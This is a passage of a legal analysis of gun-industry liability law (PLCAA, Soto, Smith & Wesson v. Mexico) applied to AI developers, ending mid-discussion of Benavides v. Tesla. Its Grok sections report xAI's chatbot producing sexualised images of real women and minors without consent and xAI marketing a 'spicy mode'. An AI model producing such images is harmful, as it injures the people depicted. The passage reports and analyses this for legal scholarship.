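In 2021, New York passed a law that avoids the argument about general statutes by naming the gun industry. A gun company must not knowingly or recklessly endanger the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct in making, selling or marketing its products. It must also use "reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent unlawful use of those products. Individuals can sue under the law, as can state and local governments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won't Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law* (2026). Plaintiffs have used it against makers of "ghost guns", which have no serial numbers and are assembled from kits.

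Much of the new law's wording comes from the criminal nuisance statute that failed in the 2008 Beretta case, with the important change that the new law applies to only one industry. Clement, Murphy and colleagues (2026) count ten other states with laws that gun companies object to for the same reason. They wrote their *Reply Brief for Petitioners* for several manufacturers and the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), a gun industry trade group. Illinois's 2023 law also deals with advertising directly, forbidding gun companies to advertise in ways that appear to encourage unlawful paramilitary activity or to encourage children to buy or use guns illegally.

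The NSSF and the manufacturers asked the federal courts to strike down the New York law as a whole. In *NSSF v. James*, decided in July 2025, the Second Circuit refused. It held that the law falls within the first of the three categories from 2008 because it expressly regulates firearms, and it again declined to limit the exception to statutes as specific as the two examples Congress gave. Judge Jacobs agreed that precedent required this result, but he called the law "nothing short of an attempt to end-run PLCAA". He would have required a qualifying statute to tell companies clearly what they must do.

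Clement and colleagues argued that the ruling lets any state defeat the PLCAA by copying a general duty of care into a statute about guns. They also said it conflicts with *Ileto* and with a 2008 decision by the District of Columbia's highest court, which held that a law about assault weapons did not qualify for the exception. New York replied that *Ileto* involved general laws, while the District's law imposed strict liability, meaning a company must pay even if it did nothing wrong. The reply about the District is persuasive because a company cannot "knowingly" violate a law that does not require it to do anything differently.

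The companies are right that the result is strange. A duty to act reasonably does not trigger the exception if it applies to everyone, but does if it applies only to the industry Congress set out to protect. Still, it is hard to argue that an exception for statutes "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns excludes the New York law. Even Robinson would have applied the exception to laws specifically about selling and marketing guns, although he might have objected to a standard as general as reasonableness.

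On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal. The denial leaves the New York law in force but does not mean the justices agree with the Second Circuit. The companies had challenged the law on its face, not as applied to particular conduct, so a gunmaker can still argue that the PLCAA bars a particular suit. To use the exception, each plaintiff must also prove a knowing violation and proximate cause, neither of which the New York law expressly requires.

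### Why Mexico lost in the Supreme Court

Mexico's case tested a different argument for applying the exception. In 2021, the country's government sued seven American gunmakers and a distributor over the cost of gun violence in Mexico. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), it pointed out that Mexico had only one legal gun shop and that most guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes came from the defendants. It alleged that some American dealers were illegally selling guns to traffickers for the drug cartels.

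The federal laws against such sales plainly apply to selling guns, but it was the dealers who had allegedly broken them. Mexico therefore argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, revived it in January 2024. That August, the trial judge ruled that his court had no jurisdiction over six of the eight companies, leaving only Smith & Wesson and the distributor Interstate Arms. On June 5, 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the PLCAA barred the suit.

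Federal law treats a person who aids and abets a crime as if he had committed it. Justice Kagan, who wrote the opinion, explained that the helper must do something to further the crime and must intend it to succeed, so knowing that a crime will probably happen is not enough. She took much of her reasoning from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which concerned a civil claim for aiding terrorism.

In Twitter v. Taamneh, relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money, that their algorithms recommended its posts, and that they did too little to remove the group. Justice Thomas, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that this did not amount to aiding the attack. A defendant must take part in the wrong consciously and culpably, in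 a way that helps it succeed. The companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and their algorithms matched posts to people regardless of what the posts were about. Thomas compared them to phone companies, which do not become accomplices when someone arranges a drug deal by phone.

A company can still be liable under *Taamneh*. The more a defendant helps, the less a plaintiff must prove about its state of mind, and vice versa. A company that gave a wrongdoer special treatment, or had a legal duty to stop him, would be easier to hold responsible. Someone suing over a service with millions of ordinary users usually struggles to connect the company to the particular wrong.

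Kagan contrasted *Taamneh* with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could lawfully have used. It encouraged him to buy more by offering discounts on large orders. The Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. The promotion mattered because the company directed it at a buyer whose orders made little sense unless he was breaking the law.

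Mexico's allegations looked more like those in *Taamneh*. Kagan accepted that the manufacturers knew that some dealers sold to traffickers, but Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with. The manufacturers sold mostly to wholesalers, who then sold to dealers, and the complaint did not adequately show that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not imposed stricter rules on dealers, such as a ban on bulk sales. Kagan treated this as a failure to act, which rarely makes anyone an accomplice.

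Mexico had also alleged that the manufacturers designed and marketed guns to appeal to the cartels. It cited military-style rifles, as well as pistols with Spanish names or images from Mexican history, such as a portrait of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Kagan answered that ordinary Americans lawfully buy military-style rifles in large numbers, and that the Spanish names might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic customers. In her view, the guns' additional popularity with cartel members did not show that the manufacturers wanted to help them commit crimes.

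Her answer about marketing matters for AI because many promotions have both lawful and unlawful audiences. The image tool's No Limits button might attract adult artists as well as people who want nude pictures of their classmates, so by itself it would probably not make the developer an accomplice. A launch post that showed users how to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image would be much stronger evidence, because it is hard to think of a lawful audience for such a post.

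But *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* does not decide whether such promotion is negligent or unfair. Mexico used the marketing as evidence that the manufacturers meant to help criminals. The families in *Soto* alleged that the advertising itself was illegal, so they did not have to show that Remington wanted anyone to commit a school shooting. The classmate's negligence and unfair-practice claims would not require proof of such intent either.

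The Court did not decide which statutes are "applicable". It also did not decide whether the link between the manufacturers and Mexico's costs was close enough for proximate cause, because the suit failed before that question arose. In a separate opinion, Justice Thomas suggested that a plaintiff might need an earlier court finding that the company had broken the law. That rule would be a serious obstacle to suits like *Soto*, where the families relied on a violation that no court had yet found. Justice Jackson, also writing separately, objected that Mexico was asking judges to impose restrictions on the industry that legislatures had declined to adopt.

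### The suits over advertising

On April 22, 2022, a 23-year-old man fired about 239 times from a flat overlooking the Edmund Burke School in Washington, then killed himself. Karen Lowy, who was waiting in her car for her daughter, and Antonio Harris, a security guard, survived severe injuries. In 2023, they sued more than a dozen makers of guns, accessories and ammunition in federal court in Virginia, where the gunman had lived.

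The plaintiffs alleged that the companies violated Virginia's False Advertising Statute and Consumer Protection Act by aiming combat-themed advertising at impulsive young men, including through social media accounts without age restrictions. They also accused some of the companies of breaking the National Firearms Act and Virginia's machine gun law. Because both of those laws expressly regulate guns, these claims gave the plaintiffs another possible way to meet the exception.

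The trial judge dismissed the suits in July 2024. He held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not connected their injuries closely enough to the companies' conduct, and that the PLCAA barred their claims in any case. On February 11, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, reversed his decision by two votes to one in *Lowy v. Daniel Defense, LLC*. Judge King's majority opinion found that the plaintiffs had alleged enough of a connection for standing at this early stage, while Judge Quattlebaum disagreed.

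King did not decide whether the PLCAA barred the claims, although both sides had asked the court to do so. The trial judge had found that the court had no power to hear the case and then ruled on its merits anyway, which a federal court cannot do. King therefore cancelled the PLCAA ruling without saying whether it was right. Quattlebaum thought the suits should fail even if the plaintiffs had standing, because they had not plausibly alleged proximate cause, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Tort* (2026). He also saw no error in dismissing the claims against most of the companies under the PLCAA. The decision revived the advertising claims, but it is not a precedent for or against *Soto* on what "applicable" means.

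The gunmakers then asked the Supreme Court to intervene. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Murphy, Rowen and Garcia (2026) called the claims "squarely foreclosed" by the PLCAA but asked the justices to decide only a question about standing. West Virginia and 21 other states supported the gunmakers. According to the Supreme Court's docket for *Daniel Defense, LLC, et al., Petitioners v. Karen Lowy* (2026), the justices were due to consider the petition on December 4. Three days later, Edwards (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Punts on Gun Industry's Latest Legal Fight* that the Court had declined to halt the suits. By then, the plaintiffs had proposed a new version of their complaint, alleging that the gunman bought some products directly from two of the companies.

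An Illinois ruling follows *Soto* more closely. Victims of the 2022 Independence Day parade shooting in Highland Park, where a gunman killed seven people, sued Smith & Wesson, alleging that it promoted its military-style rifles to young men with advertisements that resembled first-person shooter games. Illinois had not yet passed its law on gun advertising when the shooting happened, so the victims relied on the state's general consumer protection statutes. In *Roberts v. Smith & Wesson Brands*, a trial judge held on April 1, 2025, that those statutes apply to the sale and marketing of guns and allowed the suit to proceed.

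Families of people killed at a supermarket in Boulder, Colorado, in 2021 are suing Sturm, Ruger in Connecticut, where the company has its headquarters, over its marketing of the AR-style pistol the gunman used. On November 12, 2025, the judge in *Stanisic v. Sturm, Ruger* wrote that a statute can trigger the exception even if private people cannot sue under it. In states where only officials can enforce some advertising laws, a victim may therefore be able to rely on a violation of those laws while suing for negligence.

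Families of children killed at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022 have sued Daniel Defense, the rifle maker that is also a defendant in *Lowy*. They say the gunman ordered his rifle from the company's website within minutes of turning 18. A direct sale makes it easier to argue that the company's own marketing reached the killer than it was in *Soto*, where the killer's mother had bought the rifle from a shop. In 2024, the families also sued Instagram's owner, Meta, and Activision, which publishes the *Call of Duty* games, alleging that both had helped to promote the rifle to the Uvalde gunman.

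The main rulings all came before any trial:

| Case | Marketing alleged | Legal route | Stage reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ileto v. Glock* (2009) | Supplying more guns than lawful buyers wanted | California's general negligence and nuisance statutes | Appeal after dismissal | PLCAA barred the claims |
| *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019) | Advertising a rifle to civilians for combat | Connecticut's unfair trade practices statute | Appeal after the trial judge struck the complaint | Advertising claim revived; $73 million settlement in 2022 |
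| *Prescott v. Slide Fire* (2019) | Deceptive marketing of bump stocks | Negligence, using Nevada's deceptive trade practices law | Motion to dismiss | Negligence claim went forward |
| *Roberts v. Smith & Wesson* (April 2025, Highland Park) | Advertising rifles to young men in the style of video games | Illinois consumer protection statutes | Motion to dismiss | Statutes opened the exception; suit went forward |
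| *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (June 2025) | Designs and names meant to attract cartels | Aiding and abetting illegal gun sales | Supreme Court review of a motion to dismiss | PLCAA barred the suit |
| *NSSF v. James* (July 2025) | None; the industry was challenging a law | New York's 2021 law on the gun industry | Appeal; Supreme Court declined review in June 2026 | Law remains in force |
| *Stanisic v. Sturm, Ruger* (November 2025, Boulder) | Marketing of an AR-style pistol | Connecticut's unfair trade practices statute | Trial court, before trial | A statute can open the exception without giving victims a right to sue |
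| *Lowy v. Daniel Defense* (February 2026) | Combat-themed advertising aimed at young men | Virginia's false advertising and consumer protection laws, plus gun laws | Appeal after dismissal; petition to the Supreme Court | Suits revived; PLCAA question undecided |

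## The view that promoting an uncensored mode is itself the wrong

The closest AI equivalent of *Soto* is a group of lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI marketed Grok partly as a product that would do what its rivals wouldn't, and users then used it to make huge numbers of sexual images of real people. In 2026, victims, a city and two states sued. xAI became part of SpaceX that February and has since changed its name, but it did nearly all the promotion at issue as xAI.

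Promoting an uncensored mode is arguably a wrong in itself because it attracts people who want to misuse the product. Somebody who wants a sexual image of a real person will probably meet a few refusals and then look for a system that complies. A developer that advertises its product as doing what others refuse to do will reach that person, along with many people who only want rude jokes or lawful adult art, and will earn money if that person subscribes. A rival with equally weak filters that never advertised them would attract fewer such people. The developer can also drop a slogan without taking anything away from adults who use the tool lawfully, whereas a filter may block lawful pictures as well as unlawful ones.

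### How xAI promoted Grok

Musk announced in April 2023 that he would build an alternative to ChatGPT because he thought OpenAI was training it to be "politically correct". xAI launched Grok that November, describing it as rebellious and promising that it would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Virginia and the victims in two class actions now quote that promise against the company.

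The promise shows that xAI wanted a reputation for refusing less. It is weak evidence that xAI was promoting sexual images, because the first Grok could not make images, as the victims' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser acknowledge in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026). Given what Musk disliked about ChatGPT, "spicy" probably meant politically incorrect.

The word "spicy" took on a plainly sexual meaning on August 4, 2025, when xAI released Grok Imagine, a set of tools for making images and short videos. According to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), an employee boasted that its videos "have a spicy mode that can do nudity", and xAI advertised the mode as a benefit of its SuperGrok subscriptions, which cost $30 or $300 a month. Eleven days before the release, a senior employee had posted that xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team. The day after the release, a reporter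 from the technology site The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity, according to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026).

On X, Musk's social network, a user could tag the @grok account under someone else's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result in public. xAI first offered this to paying users, then opened it to everyone on X on December 24, 2025. Users soon asked Grok to put women in bikinis, and then in transparent ones. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, commented "Perfect" and reacted to other people's jokes with laughing emojis. One campaign group estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

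On January 8, 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. When other users asked for an image, Grok's automatic reply included the line "You can subscribe to unlock these features" and a link to a payment page. On January 14, X announced through its safety account that it had technical measures to stop @Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

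Spicy mode belonged to Grok Imagine, a different product from the one people used to make the images that flooded X. They made those images by tagging @grok or pressing an "edit image" button, apparently without switching on spicy mode. A plaintiff whose picture appeared on X would therefore have trouble blaming spicy mode's advertising, except as part of Grok's general reputation. Musk's bikini post is more closely connected to those images. City of Baltimore argues that the post marketed the editing tool, because Musk was the public face of both companies and users were doing the same thing to women who had not agreed to it. xAI could answer that Musk was joking about himself and that nobody needs consent to post his own picture.

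### The lawsuits

State officials complained before they sued. On January 23, 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI. They accepted that other AI platforms had similar problems and that users were partly to blame, but thought that Grok "merits special attention", according to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They described some of Grok's behaviour, including spicy mode, as "a feature, not a bug". They asked how xAI would make Grok incapable of producing such images and remove existing ones, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026). They also wanted X users to be able to control whether Grok could edit their content.

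Connecticut, whose statute the Sandy Hook families had used, was one of four states that led the letter. Virginia and Oregon also signed it, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. California separately ordered xAI to stop, citing state laws on sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and unfair competition, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

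| Who sued | Where and when | Main legal basis | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One woman, later four people | Federal court, San José, January 23, 2026 | Design defect, negligence, privacy, defamation, unfair competition | Judge refused in September to pause the case or move it to Texas |
| Three Tennessee teenagers | Same court, March 16, 2026 | Federal laws on child sexual abuse material and trafficking, design defect, unfair competition | No ruling reported |
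| Baltimore | City circuit court, March 24, 2026 | The city's consumer protection ordinance | No ruling reported |
| Virginia | State court, Richmond, November 23, 2026 | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | Complaint filed |
| Oregon | State court, Multnomah County, November 23, 2026 | Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Complaint filed |

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, also sued xAI in New York over sexual images that Grok made of her. xAI responded by suing her in Texas for breaking its terms of service. In August 2026, xAI was asking a judge to let that case proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

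None of the reported rulings reaches the merits. The furthest along is the January class action, where much of the dispute has been over which court should hear the case. Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in northern Texas, and xAI argued that the plaintiffs who use X had accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice. Goldman called X's choice of court "a form of judge shopping" in an interview for KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that Judge P. Casey Pitts let the plaintiffs keep their names secret and then, in late September, kept the case in California.

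The woman who started that case, a South Carolina resident, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on January 2, 2026. The next morning she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. X took three days to remove the picture, more than a hundred people saw it, and she lost about five hours of unpaid work dealing with it. Her lawyers allege that xAI "aggressively touted its noncompliance as a selling point", meaning its failure to use industry-standard safeguards. They also compare the two weeks when anyone on X could use the image tools to a free trial, since xAI then began charging.

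The legal claims that follow are mostly about design, though that allegation sounds like a wrongful marketing claim. Even the unfair competition claim is based on xAI making and publishing the images, and it does not mention advertising. The lawyers use the selling point as evidence that xAI chose to leave the safeguards out.

The Tennessee teenagers' complaint has a section on how xAI "designed and marketed" Grok's ability to make spicy content. Their lead claims, however, rely on Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain child sexual abuse crimes sue for damages. To win those claims, the teenagers would have to prove that xAI itself produced, distributed or possessed illegal images, regardless of how it advertised Grok. They also allege that xAI licensed its technology to other companies, which sold their own apps. Users of those apps might never have seen xAI's promotion.

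Marketing matters most in the three government cases. City of Baltimore lists "promoting 'Spicy' modes" among the practices it says broke the city's ordinance, although it describes this as part of an exploitative product design. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that Virginia's complaint accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" and marketing "a 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity". Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that Oregon treats the mode as part of a broader effort to set Grok apart from competitors and attract users. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX.

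### Promoted as edgy, promoted as safe

The governments accuse xAI of promoting Grok as edgy and so drawing in people who wanted what other systems refuse. They also accuse xAI and X of promoting Grok as safe when it was not, which is in tension with the first accusation. Oregon made both accusations on the day it sued. In its press release, which Duncan (2026) posted as *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, Oregon begins by accusing the companies of promoting X and Grok "as safe". A few lines later, its attorney general complains that they promoted the lack of safety measures as "spicy mode".

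The promoted-as-safe theory is an ordinary deception claim. The government must show that something the company told consumers, or failed to tell them, was likely to mislead them about something that mattered. Baltimore's ordinance follows Maryland's consumer law, under which a prohibited practice is unlawful "whether or not any consumer in fact has been misled, deceived, or damaged". The city therefore does not have to find a user whom the marketing influenced, or even a victim. New Mexico's verdict against Meta shows that a jury may be receptive to a case based partly on what a technology company hid about safety.

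The evidence that xAI misled people varies in quality. X had a rule of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and xAI's policy banned pornographic likenesses of real people. The companies can reply that these rules are for users and don't guarantee that nobody will break them. Baltimore answers that the companies' own product, Grok, was breaking the rules. The city also relies on Senate testimony that X's chief executive gave in January 2024, before Grok could make images, and on a web page with detailed assurances about spicy mode. The page was not on xAI's main site, so the city will need to prove that the company was responsible for it.

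X's announcement of January 14 is more specific and so easier to test. Oregon cites later tests in which Grok could still produce sexualised images in some circumstances, and Virginia alleges that people could still make them through the separate Grok app and website. But the announcement was about the @Grok account on X. A jury could find it literally true but still misleading, because most people would have understood it to mean that xAI had fixed the problem.

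The promoted-as-edgy theory is an unfairness claim, as in *Soto*. It does not require a false statement, so it can apply even though Grok did produce what xAI had promised. Under the stricter federal test that Palmer mentioned, a government could easily show that victims had no reasonable way to avoid the injury, because people cannot stop strangers from uploading their photographs. The government would find it much harder to separate the injury the promotion caused from the injury the tool would have caused anyway.

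American courts generally let plaintiffs plead alternative theories, even inconsistent ones, so the governments can formally make both accusations. In front of a jury, though, xAI could use each accusation to rebut the other. If the public learned from spicy mode that Grok had few limits, a reasonable consumer would have been less likely to believe it was safe. The written policies that support the deception claim also banned sexual images of real people, which makes them xAI's best evidence that it never promoted such images.

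The governments could reconcile the two by treating everything xAI published as a single message that Grok will make nudes, but not of real people. They say the second part was false. This is a coherent deception case, and probably their best one. But in making it they would concede that the product xAI advertised was lawful, and so give up most of the theory that promoting Grok as edgy was itself wrongful.

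That trade is a good one for a state such as Virginia, which is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation and can collect on deception alone. The safety statements help a victim much less, because the user who harmed her was not relying on them. They help her only if they persuaded her to post the photograph. The classmate in the fake-nude example uploaded nothing, so she could not argue this. One of the plaintiffs in the January class action seems unable to argue it either, because she does not appear to use X and alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. Her lawyers brought no deception claim, so they have avoided the conflict.

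### Inducement

Outside the gun cases, the best precedent for treating the promotion itself as the wrong comes from copyright law. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film studios and record companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away software for swapping files between users' computers. Most of the files people swapped were copyrighted. The companies relied on a 1984 ruling about Sony's Betamax video recorder, which protects the seller of a product with substantial lawful uses even if the seller knows that some customers will copy illegally.

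Justice Souter, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that this protection does not extend to a company that distributes a product with the object of promoting its unlawful use, which lawyers call inducement. A plaintiff can prove that object by "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement". Souter pointed out that both companies had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service notorious for piracy. Neither had tried to develop a filter, and both sold advertising, so they earned more when people swapped more files. He added that neither the missing filter nor knowledge that customers were breaking the law would have been enough without other evidence of intent.

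xAI's conduct with Grok resembles much of this. It courted people whom other AI systems had refused, allegedly left out standard filters, and sold the spicy mode by subscription. But the audiences differed. Napster's former users were known for copying music illegally, while the people ChatGPT has refused include novelists, adult artists and people who wanted crude jokes about politicians.

A large advantage of an inducement claim over a claim like the one in *Soto* is that the plaintiff need not link the misuse to the marketing. Souter used the companies' messages as evidence of their intent, and thought it did not matter whether some of StreamCast's planned advertisements had ever reached the public. In *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must connect the infringement to the product, but not to the promotional message. If the same approach applied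 to Grok, a victim who proved that xAI wanted users to undress strangers would not have to find out which posts a particular user had read.

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music, though the amount was later overturned. The Court ruled for the provider. Justice Thomas wrote that a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the company induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no significant lawful use. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

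*Cox* leaves *Grokster* in force and makes promotion more important, because a plaintiff can no longer win by showing that a company knew what its customers were doing and kept serving them. Under that rule, xAI's decision to keep its image tools running in early January 2026 would not be enough, even though newspapers around the world had reported the abuse. A plaintiff also could not easily argue that xAI had tailored Grok to abuse, since people use it to answer questions and make ordinary pictures. That argument would be stronger against an app that only removes clothes from photographs. Against Grok, the plaintiff would need proof that xAI encouraged the unlawful use, and a spicy mode for adult content does not clearly show that.

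Both rulings are about copyright, so a judge hearing a privacy or negligence claim could apply their reasoning but would not have to. The victims also argue, as the record companies could not, that Grok itself made the images and published them on X, which would make xAI the wrongdoer instead of the wrongdoer's supplier. If a court agrees, they will not need to prove inducement.

### Grok and the *Soto* checklist

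If the South Carolina woman rewrote her unfair competition claim to target xAI's promotion, California's statute would suit it. The law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, which is at least as broad as Connecticut's wording, and people who were never customers can sue under it if they have lost money or property. Its remedies are more limited than Connecticut's, because private plaintiffs can get an injunction and restitution but not damages.

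The next requirement is that the company promoted a dangerous product for an illegal use. In some respects her evidence is better than the Sandy Hook families' was. Remington's catalogues suggested a mood through images such as photographs of soldiers, while xAI named a specific function, announced it and listed it as a subscription benefit. The purpose of a "spicy mode" is clear from its name. In its 2023 launch promise, xAI also defined Grok by what other systems reject, and much of what they reject is harmful.

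But the argument for illegality is much weaker here. Palmer could reason that civilians who carry out military assaults are necessarily committing crimes. Adults who make sexual images of imaginary people are generally doing nothing illegal, and xAI's known promotion of spicy mode did not mention real people who had not consented. A lawyer for the victims might reply that the internet already has plenty of lawful pornography, so a large part of what an image generator adds must be the ability to choose who appears in it. That is plausible, but the demand could also come from people who want invented characters. Kagan's answer to Mexico, that guns with Spanish names also appeal to law-abiding customers, applies fairly well to spicy mode.

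Musk's bikini post comes closer to promoting the actual misuse, because he joined in while users were altering pictures of women. But a bikini picture may not be illegal. The Take It Down Act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so the South Carolina woman's picture would probably fall outside it. She would have to argue that the post encouraged some other legal wrong, such as the commercial use of a person's likeness, or that it was unfair even though it promoted nothing illegal, which would go further than *Soto*.

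She would also have to keep her objection to the promotion separate from her objection to the product, as the families did. None of the Grok suits does this cleanly. The complaints switch between the missing filters and the advertising, often within a sentence, and Baltimore's list of violations mentions promoting spicy modes only once, as an example of bad design. In a state like Connecticut, where the product liability statute replaces other claims over defects, a judge might treat such a complaint entirely as a design case.

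Time limits are not much of an obstacle. The spicy mode advertising and Musk's post were months old at most when she sued. Even the November 2023 promise was little more than two years old, within a three-year limit like Connecticut's.

Showing that the marketing influenced the wrongdoer is in one way simpler with Grok than in *Soto*, where the killer's mother had bought the rifle. The person who altered the South Carolina woman's photograph was using xAI's product directly, on the network where Musk was posting about it. But she does not identify that person, and her complaint does not connect them to any particular promotion. Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon can avoid much of this difficulty by relying on deception claims, which depend on what the statements conveyed to consumers.

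She was a direct victim, and her lost wages are a small financial loss. Most of her injury is distress, which *Soto* did not clearly cover and which California's unfair competition law does not compensate. The PLCAA protects only the gun industry, so she would not need to fit one of its exceptions. xAI may still invoke Section 230, the 1996 statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else supplied.

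## The view that marketing is evidence and the wrong lies in the design

The private lawsuits over Grok mostly challenge its design. Ashley St. Clair calls Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed", and the plaintiffs in the January class action blame xAI for omitting standard safety measures, according to the ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* (2026). On the view behind these claims, a developer does wrong if it sells a tool without a safeguard that a reasonable developer would have included. Promoting an uncensored mode isn't wrong in itself, but it helps to prove what the developer expected when it left the safeguard out.

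On this view, the classmate in the fake-nude example no longer has to prove that the slogan encouraged anything illegal, or that the student ever saw it. But she does have to name a safer design and show that it was unreasonable to leave it out.

### What a maker has to foresee

Many American courts take their design test from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under this test, as in New Jersey's jury instructions, a design is defective if leaving out a reasonable safer design made the product not reasonably safe. The test covers misuse that a reasonable seller would have foreseen. The maker of a kitchen chair should expect people to stand on it, but not to prop up a car with it. The Restatement's official comments say that sellers need not take precautions against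 every conceivable abuse, and that courts should consider what consumers expect of a product, including expectations that its marketing has created.

The classic case on marketing and foreseeable misuse involved a car that could go faster than its tyres were designed for. Early on June 6, 1976, Shelby Leleux was driving his new Mercury Cougar at over 100 miles an hour on a Louisiana back road when the tread came off a rear tyre. The car hit a concrete culvert, killing Leleux and seriously injuring his passenger. Ford had given the Cougar a 425-horsepower engine, but Goodyear had designed and tested the tyres only for speeds up to about 85. The owner's manual said that continuous driving above 90 required high-speed tyres, but it did not say whether the car had them.

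Ford argued that driving so fast was misuse. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, disagreed in *Lebouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980). Louisiana law made Ford responsible for dangers in "normal use", which included every reasonably foreseeable use. The court wrote that Ford had marketed the car "with an intended and recognized appeal to youthful drivers", and that much of the car's allure lay in its power and speed. It concluded that Ford should have expected buyers to exceed 85 miles an hour now and then, and thought it would be "blinking reality" to suppose that Ford had not expected this, even though speeding is illegal.

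Lawyers can cite this decision as authority that marketing bears on foreseeability. It is weaker authority that marketing makes a difference, because the car's engine alone would have made fast driving foreseeable. The court also mentioned no advertisements. It said the car's allure was "no doubt exploited in its marketing", but it was guessing this from the product.

In 1967, another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, had reached nearly the opposite result. It held in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* that a carmaker did not have to guard against "grossly careless misuse" by reckless drivers or hide a car's reserve power in its advertising. The judges relied partly on an earlier decision that their court abandoned in 1977, so *Schemel* now carries less weight. The dangers in the two cases also differed, because everybody knows that speeding is dangerous but few drivers would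 have known that the Cougar's tyres might come apart. When Goodyear ran tyres of this type at 95 to 100 miles an hour for half an hour, about 10% failed.

Louisiana has since replaced "normal use" with the narrower "reasonably anticipated use". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit later explained that makers there are no longer responsible for "every conceivable foreseeable use of a product". The change probably makes marketing more useful to plaintiffs, because a company can't easily deny that it anticipated a use it advertised.

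### Who would buy it, and for what

Advertising is good evidence of the customers a company wanted. A carmaker that advertises a powerful engine to young drivers has more reason to think about speeding than one that sells the same engine in a delivery van. The image tool's slogan, "Makes what the others won't", shows that its developer wanted people whom other systems had refused, but not what those people had asked for. Some wanted fake nudes of people they knew, while others wanted medical drawings or lawful adult art. The slogan also can't prove that the developer got the audience it wanted, for which sign-up surveys and records of what customers typed would be better evidence.

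A company can hardly call a use unforeseeable when it has advertised that use. The advertisement is close to conclusive evidence of foreseeability, but only for the advertised use and others very like it. xAI could not credibly say it was surprised that people asked spicy mode for nudity. Whether it should also have foreseen nudes of real people who had not consented depends mostly on how the tool works. If a tool only turns text into pictures of invented characters, an advertisement for nudity is weak evidence that harm to real people was foreseeable. If the tool also edits photographs of strangers, its developer should have foreseen that customers would use it to make nudes of real people.

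Even then, the marketing does not prove that such misuse would be common. Ford could have expected an occasional 100-mile-an-hour drive while correctly believing that nearly all Cougar owners would almost always stay below 85.

### What users believed, and what the maker left out

Marketing can also be evidence that a company shaped what its users thought they were allowed to do. A well-known recent example is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a set speed, but the driver still had to watch the road. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the speed control, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides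 Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

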